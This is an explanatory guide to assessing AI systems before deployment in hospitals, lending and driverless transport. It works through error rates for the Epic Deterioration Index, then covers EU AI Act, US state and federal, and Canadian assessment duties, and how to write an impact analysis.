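# Pre-deployment risk assessment for AI in healthcare, finance and transport

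## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is and who carries it out

A pre-deployment risk assessment examines and tests an AI system for possible harms before an organisation uses it on real people or real roads. Someone writes down what the system is for and whom it could hurt. Testers measure how often it makes errors, whom those errors affect, and how easily an attacker could cause more of them. At the end, a person with the authority to refuse decides whether to go ahead. Hospitals, banks, insurers and vehicle operators all follow much the same broad steps.

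The Epic Deterioration Index is a useful example. Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, offers the index to hospitals that run its software. The index uses a ward patient's records to calculate a score, which rises with the estimated risk that the patient will die or need intensive care. Staff get an alert when the score crosses a threshold that the hospital sets. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with five other scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. In 16,693 of those stays (4.6%), the patient died on a ward or went from the ward to intensive care.

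Suppose a hospital has installed the index but not yet switched it on. Edelson and colleagues warn that a score that misses sick patients may give staff a false sense of security, and that too many false alarms may lead nurses to ignore the score, or pull nurses and intensive-care beds away from patients who need them more. The score might also work well on average but badly for one group of patients, or someone might tamper with the data behind it.

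### The steps, in order

The assessment starts with the intended use, because nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing what it will be used for. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines the provider as the organisation that develops and supplies a system (here Epic) and the deployer as the organisation that uses it (here the hospital). Its definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. For a ward score, these are which patients and wards it covers, who gets the alert and what that person then does. It is easy to overlook what the person does with the alert. Rapid response nurses received alerts on mobile devices at four of the seven Yale campuses but not at the other three, so one health system was already using its scores in two different ways. A September 2026 scoping review, *AI for Health Care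 Quality and Patient Safety*, advises health systems to require a clear clinical action for every output, and evidence that staff can fit it into the ward's routine.

The next step is an impact analysis, which sets out who may be harmed, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. This helps to sort a long list of risks, but it gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1). The toolkit's table of impact levels covers money, downtime, complaints and lost trust but not injury or death, so a hospital would have to write its own entries for those.

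Then the testers measure performance on test data, which they keep apart from the training data the model learned from because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and fail on new ones. The developers of eCARTv5, a rival ward score, built it on 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals and then tested it on 1,769,461 admissions in a separate retrospective cohort, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Clinicians call such a test "validation", but in the AI Act "validation data" means data for tuning a model. To test for bias, the testers repeat the measurements for each group. The most important groups are those that share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Edelson and colleagues report their patients' race and sex but break accuracy down only by campus, so a hospital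 cannot learn from their main comparison whether the index works equally well for Black and white patients.

Security tests examine how the system behaves when someone tries to make it fail, either by tampering with its training data or by altering the inputs to the finished model. For a score used on a hospital ward, testers first need to establish who can write to the patient record.

The decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. *Article 9*, also from the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable and to test the systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Otherwise, anyone who sees the results first can choose thresholds that the system already meets. The last step before launch is to plan how the system will be monitored.

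### Counting right and wrong alerts

Most of the numbers in an assessment come from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts every case by what the system indicated and what then happened. Edelson and colleagues give enough figures to build one for the Epic index at a threshold of 41. A hospital stay counts as an alert if the score reached 41 at any point before the patient deteriorated or went home.

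| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13,685 | 107,786 | 121,471 |
| No alert | 3,008 | 238,447 | 241,455 |
| Total | 16,693 | 346,233 | 362,926 |

The top row holds the true positives (13,685) and the false positives (107,786). Below them are the false negatives, the 3,008 sick patients for whom no alert came, and the true negatives. Three rates follow:

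- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches: 13,685 / 16,693 = 82.0%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags: 107,786 / 346,233 = 31.1%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right: 13,685 / 121,471 = 11.3%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with positive predictive value. A false positive rate of 31% means that 31% of healthy patients trigger an alert, not that 31% of alerts are false. Here almost 89% of alerts are false, because healthy patients outnumber deteriorating ones by about twenty to one and even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. For the same reason, positive predictive value can change from one hospital to another. If a second hospital had the same sensitivity and false positive rate, but only 2% of its patients deteriorated, about 5%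 of its alerts would be right.

With a threshold of 54 instead of 41, the index flags 37,996 stays. Positive predictive value rises to 23.6% and the false positive rate falls to 8.4%, but sensitivity drops to 53.7%, so the index misses 7,726 patients instead of 3,008. Median lead time, with missed patients counted as zero hours, falls from 31 hours to one. The choice of threshold depends on how many alerts the nurses can answer and how serious a miss is.

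The results also depend on what the testers count. The table above counts hospital stays. When Edelson and colleagues counted individual score readings, and asked whether the patient deteriorated within the next 24 hours, the same index at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 50.7% and a positive predictive value of 6.3%. A supplier could truthfully quote either pair of figures, so an assessor should ask whether the quoted figures are based on stays or readings.

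Suppliers more often quote a single summary figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It is calculated without setting a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models but poor for predicting what a ward will experience. It also varies by site. The index scored 0.81 across the Yale system but ranged from 0.73 at one campus to 0.86 at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own three sites. Epic's sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Even when a supplier's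 average holds up, it is weak evidence of how the model will perform at a particular hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently on their own patients first.

An assessment also needs to compare the system with a baseline. The National Early Warning Score is a simple points-based score that a nurse can work out without a computer. At its usual moderate-risk threshold, it identified 14,055 of the deteriorating Yale patients and produced 115,301 alerts. That was 370 more patients than the Epic index identified, with 6,170 fewer alerts. On these figures, a hospital already using the score would have little reason to replace it with the index, even if the index seemed to perform reasonably well when assessed alone.

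### Why healthcare, finance and transport

The AI Act classes many systems in these sectors as high-risk and gives its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes credit scoring because it determines who gets money, housing, electricity and telephone service, and because it may continue old patterns of discrimination. It also covers the pricing of health and life insurance and the triage of emergency patients, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. *Recital 47* (European Commission) says diagnostic and decision-support systems should be reliable and accurate because the stakes for life and health are so high. In transport, the classification depends on safety components, which are parts whose failure endangers people or property. *Recital 49* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers these components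 in products under existing safety laws, including vehicle laws.

The main harm differs by sector, and so does the type of error that deserves most attention. In hospitals, it is the false negative, a patient whose illness nobody notices in time. For a lender whose model flags likely defaulters, it is the false positive, a refusal to someone who would have repaid. These false positives are especially hard to count because the lender never sees whether a-rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas a hospital eventually finds out what happened to patients who triggered no alert. In transport, the main harm is a collision, which can result from missing a pedestrian or from braking hard for an obstacle that is not there. The injured person may be a cyclist who never agreed to the risk. A vehicle at speed also leaves almost no time to check a doubtful result, whereas a nurse can look at a patient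 again after a doubtful score.

### Who can do what

No single organisation can do the whole assessment well. The provider has the model and the training data, so it can check that data for gaps or tampering, change the inputs and retrain the model. It is also usually the only party that can repair a fault. But it doesn't know the deployer's patients or how many nurses work at night. The deployer knows both, and can test the model on its own records, choose the threshold and refuse to go live. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) divides the work similarly. Developers prepare the data and train the model, while those in the deployer role check it beyond the training and test data, pilot it and make sure it works with existing systems.

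In practice, the line between developer and deployer is not always clear, because a hospital may partly train the model it uses. Epic recommends that hospitals adapt the second version of its sepsis model to their own patients using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, as Patel and colleagues report. Small hospitals may struggle to gather that many. Three of the seven Yale campuses had fewer than 35,000 ward stays in more than four and a half years, though emergency visits would add to their totals. Many deployers do less than Epic recommends. Of 2,425 US hospitals with predictive models, 61% check accuracy locally, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*.

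An outside auditor can bring independence but needs the other two parties to give it access. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. It calls auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation they audit and external if they don't, so a consultancy that a bank hires to audit it is internal. External auditors choose their own targets and typically struggle to get the information they need. Paid auditors can have the same trouble. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that firms may withhold training data, models or governance records to protect commercial secrets, because they put delivery first, because they don't see the risk, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken security. According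 to techUK's *One year on*, a consortium chaired by BCS, a professional body for computing, is responsible for mapping what auditors need to see.

Edelson and colleagues could find no published or peer-reviewed account of how Epic developed and validated its index. To their knowledge, they were the first to publish its error rates at every threshold. eCART came first in their comparison, and the study's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART. Readers can redo the sums from the published tables, and the affiliation doesn't make the counts wrong, but a hospital about to buy eCART would still want people with no stake in the product to repeat the result.

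### What only monitoring can show

Organisations assess a system before use to decide whether to start using it, then monitor it while it runs to decide whether to continue. They sometimes rely on monitoring to find faults that an earlier test would have caught. Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before anyone independent had evaluated it, according to an October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Clinicians had not noticed the problem because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot tell how often the model is wrong overall. A silent run on each hospital's own patients, with the alerts hidden from clinicians, would probably have exposed it before launch.

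Other problems appear only once people use the system. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service keeps running, how people interact with it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. The report is mainly about generative AI, but most of this also applies to a ward score. Its accuracy drifts as patients and treatments change, and nurses may come to trust it too much or stop reading it.

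Most importantly, hospitals can learn whether the alerts help anyone only by using them. Edelson and colleagues say they do not know whether any of the six scores finds deterioration that clinicians had not already spotted. They cite a small study at Stanford University in which patients who crossed the Epic index's alert threshold appeared less likely to need an emergency escalation of care than patients who did not. A test on old records could not have produced that finding, because any benefit would have come from what staff did after the alert.

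If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers on the ward, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, which counts as a false positive in the confusion matrix. A useful score can therefore look worse after launch than it did before, so the monitoring plan has to track what staff did as well as the score. The UK government toolkit suggests automatic warnings when live performance departs from the test results, and a procedure for bypassing or switching off the system. Before launch, while nobody yet depends on the score, the hospital should agree on the figures that would trigger a shutdown.

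## Establishing which assessments the law requires

As of December 2026, few organisations face a general legal duty to assess an AI system before they use it. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado, the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, repealed it before it took effect. But California's privacy rules require risk assessments, and a White House memorandum requires them of federal agencies. Sector rules, such as medical device law, also apply.

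An assessor can find out what applies to a given system by answering four questions in order:

1. Where will people use the system, and is the organisation its provider or its deployer?
2. Does the law class that use as high-risk, or "high-impact" in the US memorandum?
3. Has the duty begun, and does it cover systems already on the market?
4. Who must do the assessment, and who must see the result?

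### Two routes to high-risk status in the EU

The AI Act covers any provider that supplies systems in the EU, wherever it is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so it applies to a US company that scores loan applicants for a French bank. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after this year's changes. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk because of either what it is used for or the product it belongs to.

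The uses listed in Annex III include credit scoring, insurance pricing, emergency triage, ambulance dispatch and public authorities' decisions about who qualifies for healthcare. In transport, the list covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Software that controls traffic lights would probably qualify, while a car's driving software comes under product law.

A provider can claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must write down its reasoning before launch and register the system. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means evaluating people by automated processing of their personal data. Credit scoring does this, so a lender is unlikely to qualify.

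The other route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A ward sepsis model would normally qualify as high-risk this way, as a medical device. The amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically, provided its failure would not endanger anyone.

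### What the provider has to test

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse relying on a sepsis model built on adult patients to assess a child. The provider must design risks out where technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers the information and training they need. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so a hospital can't assume that anyone has considered its own staffing.

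Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used, so records from Connecticut may not be enough for a hospital in Naples. The provider must examine the data for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

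That examination often needs information that privacy law protects, such as ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the amendments added, permits providers to process this information when bias testing strictly requires it and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. Deployers now have the same permission, so a bank can test a purchased model on its own applicants, though the article does not require it to.

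Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause errors). If a system continues to learn after launch, its developers must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data.

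None of these articles sets a minimum score. The provider of a sepsis model must justify what sensitivity is "appropriate", with help from technical standards that are still unfinished. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that this discretion, together with industry's part in writing the standards, could weaken the rules. They are mainly concerned with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they think measures of accuracy and robustness suit these agents poorly. They accept that the Act's general approach is arguably suitable for conventional systems, and a system that produces a ward score or credit score is much closer to those than to an agent.

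### Which deployers must assess the effect on rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to write an impact analysis focused on people's rights, called a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty covers two groups:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use almost any system listed in Annex III
- any deployer, public or private, that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance

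The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions healthcare as a public service that private organisations may provide, so a private hospital can belong to the first group. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that systems for road traffic and other critical infrastructure are the exception to that group's duty.

Article 27 applies only to Annex III uses, so a bank must write a fundamental rights impact assessment for its credit-scoring model, but a public hospital need not write one for a sepsis model that is high-risk only as a medical device. If the hospital also uses the model to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, that probably counts as triage, which Annex III lists, and the duty would apply.

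The deployer must finish the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the EU AI Act. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires its own data protection impact assessment, and the deployer can reuse relevant parts of that assessment in the FRIA.

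Deployers should also check whether they have become providers. Under Article 25, this happens if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify it, or put a lower-risk system to a high-risk use. A modification is "substantial" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. A hospital that adapts a sepsis model to its own patients as the provider intended would probably remain a deployer. If it changed the model beyond that, it could take on all the provider's duties.

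### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote for the Omnibus on 16 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. Article 113 sets the start dates but does not specify which one applies to a system that is high-risk by both routes, so it is safer to plan for the earlier.

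Under Article 111, the duties apply to a system launched before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the lawmakers' stated reasons, states that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can continue to sell the same model without further requirements. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the tests that an identical one launched a month later would need. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

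### Medical devices and vehicles after the amendment

Medical device law is in Section A, one of the two parts of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act's requirements apply to medical devices in addition to the device rules, and manufacturers may combine the paperwork. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where the Act's requirements can be limited because device law, or another law in Section A, already gives equal or better protection. Until it does, device manufacturers can't know exactly how much extra work to expect.

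Motor vehicle law is in Section B. Driving software can still count as high-risk, but hardly any of the Act applies to it directly, and Articles 9, 10, 15 and 27 do not. Vehicles need type approval, an official check that a design meets EU vehicle rules. Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new type-approval rules. According to the Omnibus recitals, vehicle law and the other Section B laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Lawmakers set a deadline of 2 August 2028 for equivalent rules on machinery, which they moved into Section B, but the vehicle articles contain no such deadline.

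### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, drops both requirements and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

The new Colorado law mostly concerns what deployers tell people about automated decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, deployers must give notice when an automated tool materially influences a decision about matters such as lending, insurance or healthcare. They must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and the person affected can ask them to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to provide a human review. Most healthcare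 providers and federally regulated medical devices are largely exempt, and the law generally treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the firm warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

In California, a business must complete a risk assessment before processing personal information in ways that present a significant risk to privacy, according to MS Law Group, a law firm. This includes putting the information into high-risk AI systems and using it to train them. The business must submit certain details to the California Privacy Protection Agency on a set schedule, and an executive must attest to them under penalty of perjury. A hospital or bank should first check whether its data are exempt, since federal privacy laws already cover most patient records and much consumer finance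 data. It should also check the date of any guide it relies on, since MS Law Group's article still lists Colorado among the states that require an assessment.

### Federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies to government-run veterans' hospitals but not to private hospitals. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human oversees that decision. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is used to diagnose patients or assess their risks, to control vehicle movements that could seriously injure people, or to make decisions on federal loans.

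Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the supplier withholds the model and code, the agency can query the system and study the answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether they suit the task
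- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- costs, and a schedule for reassessment
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The reviewer's comments must reach that person before the decision. This is a useful safeguard, though the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system.

Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people should be able to opt out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary of each.

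### Voluntary frameworks

Two well-known frameworks impose no legal duty themselves, though a contract can make either one binding. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it. Neither framework replaces the assessments above. An ISO certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so it can't show that a particular sepsis model works.

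### The argument over mandates

European lawmakers mainly argued that standards, guidance and national authorities had all fallen behind schedule. They wrote in the Omnibus recitals that starting on time risked a significant increase in costs, but gave no estimate. In the same recitals, they criticised the old definition of "safety component" as vague because it could have covered systems that endangered nobody.

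Critics called Colorado's 2024 law too complex and burdensome. Ropes & Gray report that Governor Polis signed it "with reservations" and warned that differing state laws could hamper innovation. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump similarly objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". xAI argued in court that parts of the law violated the US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

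The privacy group EPIC opposed the repeal. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it objects that the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the organisations most likely to use these tools. It also points out that people cannot sue under the new law, because only the state attorney general can enforce it.

EPIC's point about testing seems to me the strongest objection, because a notice can't replace an impact assessment. A rejected borrower can use an explanation to correct a wrong income figure, but can't tell from one letter whether a model rejects one ethnic group more often than another. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find that out.

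Late standards are a good reason to wait, and the EU mostly chose to wait. White & Case tell businesses that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". The complaint that state laws conflict is a weaker reason to abolish assessments, because a single national requirement would also solve that problem.

### Three systems compared

The table shows the cross-sector assessment duties for three systems in December 2026, and what the AI Act will add.

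| System | EU today | AI Act later | United States today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model on a hospital ward | GDPR data protection impact assessment, where required | Provider's tests from 2 August 2028 if it is a high-risk medical device; FRIA only if the use is also in Annex III, such as emergency triage | M-25-21 if a federal agency uses it; California risk assessment unless the data are exempt |
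| Credit score | GDPR data protection impact assessment, where required | Provider's tests and lender's FRIA from 2 December 2027 | M-25-21 for federal loans; California risk assessment unless the data are exempt |
| Robotaxi | GDPR data protection impact assessment, where required | No direct testing duty or FRIA; matching requirements to come through vehicle law | M-25-21 if a federal agency uses it; California risk assessment only for risky uses of personal information |

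## Writing the impact analysis

Some laws prescribe a form for the impact analysis, but the steps are much the same everywhere. The author describes the decision, lists the people it affects, names and rates the harms, chooses safeguards, and records the risk that remains.

The best time to start an impact analysis is before anyone has settled the design. Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire, for their automated decision systems. They should complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch. At the start, the author can still argue for a different model or for no model, but by launch there may be little left to change except the threshold, the staff training and the wording of notices. A hospital or bank that buys a finished product has missed the design phase,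 so it should write its analysis before it signs the contract, while it can still ask the supplier for changes or decide not to buy.

### Describing the decision

The description has to cover both the model and what people do around it. On a hospital ward, it covers everything from a nurse recording a patient's pulse to how staff respond to an alert. A lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, but someone also chooses the cut-off, a human underwriter reviews some applications, and the lender writes to the applicant with the result. Any of these steps can cause harm even if the estimate is accurate.

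A driverless fleet is harder to describe because its software makes thousands of small decisions on every trip. The author can start with the operational design domain, which means the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the vehicles are meant to drive in. The description should then cover what a vehicle does when it meets something it can't handle, and how staff in a control room can help.

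The author should also describe what happens today, without the system. If underwriters already refuse many people who would have repaid, a model that wrongly refuses fewer people is an improvement, but the analysis should still cover the people it wrongly refuses.

### Listing the people affected

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found that practitioners saw the need to define a system's effects on people other than its direct users, but struggled to do so.

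One way to find the other people affected is to trace the consequences of each output a step further. A false alarm on the ward takes a nurse away from another patient. A refused loan affects the applicant's children, and if several lenders buy the same model, one mistake can lead all of them to refuse the applicant. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. Taxi drivers may lose work even if the robotaxis never hit anyone.

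| | Ward score | Credit model | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected who never use it | Patients whose nurse is answering another alert; families | Applicants' dependants; people who don't apply because they expect a refusal | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, residents |
| Main harm to an individual | Late treatment | A refusal or a higher price for someone who would have repaid | Death or injury in a collision |
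| Can anyone undo it? | Often not | Partly, if the lender corrects it quickly | Not a death or lasting injury |
| Effects beyond the individual | Staff time and intensive-care beds shift between groups of patients | Some districts lose access to affordable credit; lenders need fewer underwriters | Fewer driving jobs; better or worse transport for people who can't drive |

An impact analysis that lists only broad categories of people can miss those most at risk. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether EU assessments protect people whose vulnerabilities overlap. An elderly patient who is also deaf, for example, may face a problem that most elderly patients and most deaf patients do not. Naming such groups also matters for the bias tests, because testers are unlikely to check a group that nobody has named.

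The people on the list can help to correct it. A wheelchair user will notice straight away that a robotaxi has no ramp, while an engineer may not. But assessors can easily skip consultation. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo et al., 2025) describes a six-week window in which equality bodies and consumer agencies comment on an assessment. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act contains no such window and no duty to consult anyone. Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups.

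### Naming and rating the harms

A usable entry in the impact analysis names a group, an event and a cause, such as "patients with darker skin get no alert because the oxygen sensor reads too high for them". "Bias" and "safety" are too vague to rate. Ferrigno and colleagues recommend a "what-if" analysis, in which the writer starts with a general scenario, such as AI in healthcare, and breaks it into specific ones, such as a score used to call a nurse to the bedside. The writer then works out which legal duties and rights are at stake in each specific scenario.

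Bogucka and colleagues' template groups risks by source. Some come from the technology, as when a hospital ward's risk score fails to flag a sick patient. Others come from how people use it, as when nurses stop reading the alerts. The last group covers wider effects on society, the economy and the environment. Analysts who know the technology well may find the first kind easily but need prompting for the rest.

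Organisations that reuse their data protection assessment form for the impact analysis may overlook other rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded research projects. It is expert advice prepared for the European Commission's research department, and is not official guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero argues that data protection assessments pay little attention to other rights in practice, although the law expects them to. A lender that used only a privacy form could document its data security fully without considering who is refused credit.

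In Mantelero's method, the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the likelihood of the harm, its severity, the number of people exposed to it, and the effort needed to remedy it. The assessor does not use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights. A free tool from the Catalan data protection authority also uses four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

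Not averaging the ratings seems right, because a credit model with excellent security and a serious discrimination problem would get a middling average that describes neither. But ratings in words can hide judgement just as numbers can, because one team may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "medium". The author should define the levels before rating anything (for example, "very high" severity means death or permanent disability) and give a reason for each rating.

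The Yale figures for the Epic Deterioration Index show how this might work for one harm, a patient who deteriorates without an alert:

- **Likelihood:** At a threshold of 41, the index missed 18% of deteriorating patients. The chance of actual harm is probably lower, because a nurse may notice the patient anyway, but it could rise if nurses come to rely on the alerts.
- **Number of people:** About 650 patients a year across the seven campuses.
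- **Severity:** Up to death.
- **Reversibility:** None, if treatment comes too late.

A serious collision may be very unlikely on any one trip by a driverless vehicle. But every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software, so a single fault can put the whole fleet at risk on the same day. The impact analysis should therefore rate the risk across the fleet as well as the risk per trip.

### Choosing safeguards and recording what remains

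The strongest safeguards change the design or the conditions of use. A fleet operator can keep its vehicles off certain roads in heavy rain, and a hospital can lower the alert threshold if it has enough nurses to respond. Human checks are the next strongest. For example, an underwriter can review every refusal close to the cut-off. Notices and complaint procedures are weaker because they depend on the person harmed knowing that something went wrong.

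Each safeguard needs an owner and some evidence that it works. Review by a clinician, for example, is a weak safeguard if the clinician has ten seconds per case. After choosing the safeguards, the author rates each harm again and keeps both ratings, so that readers can see how much of the improvement depends on people doing what the plan assumes. The record should also name whoever accepts the remaining risk.

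### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's tool turns this work into points. A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers produce an impact level, which determines what the department must do next. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page, dated 28 May 2026, gives these maximum scores:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
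| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level:

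- Up to 25%: Level I (little or no impact)
- 26–50%: Level II (moderate)
- 51–75%: Level III (high)
- 76% or more: Level IV (very high)

Suppose a department is building a model to help officers decide disability claims, and its risk answers add up to 90 points. That is 53% of the maximum of 169, so the system is at Level III. If the department has 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, its score isn't reduced. One more point would take it past 80%, and it would deduct 13.5 points from its raw score. The remaining 76.5 points are 45% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II. Requirements such as human involvement can be lighter at lower levels, so a single answer about, say, an audit log could affect how closely officers have to supervise the model.

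The final level doesn't show the judgements behind the points. The data questions can add more to the score than the impact questions. If a system got the worst possible score on all 20 impact questions and no points anywhere else, it would have 52 points, or 31%, which is Level II. No real system would score like that, but the example shows that harm to people can count for far less than its severity suggests. Consultation also counts for so little that a department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, since the deduction requires only 62 of the 67 points available on the de-risking questions.

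The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate the risk on risk questions, since a team that does not know how long the effects of a wrong decision will last would record the mildest answer.

### A completed assessment

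Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these recalculations arise each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model sorts old claims by whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" claims and give officers the rest.

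The model scored 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and was rated Level I. The mitigation score was far too low for the deduction. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, whose maximum scores may differ from today's. On the current scale, 30 risk points would be 18% of the maximum.

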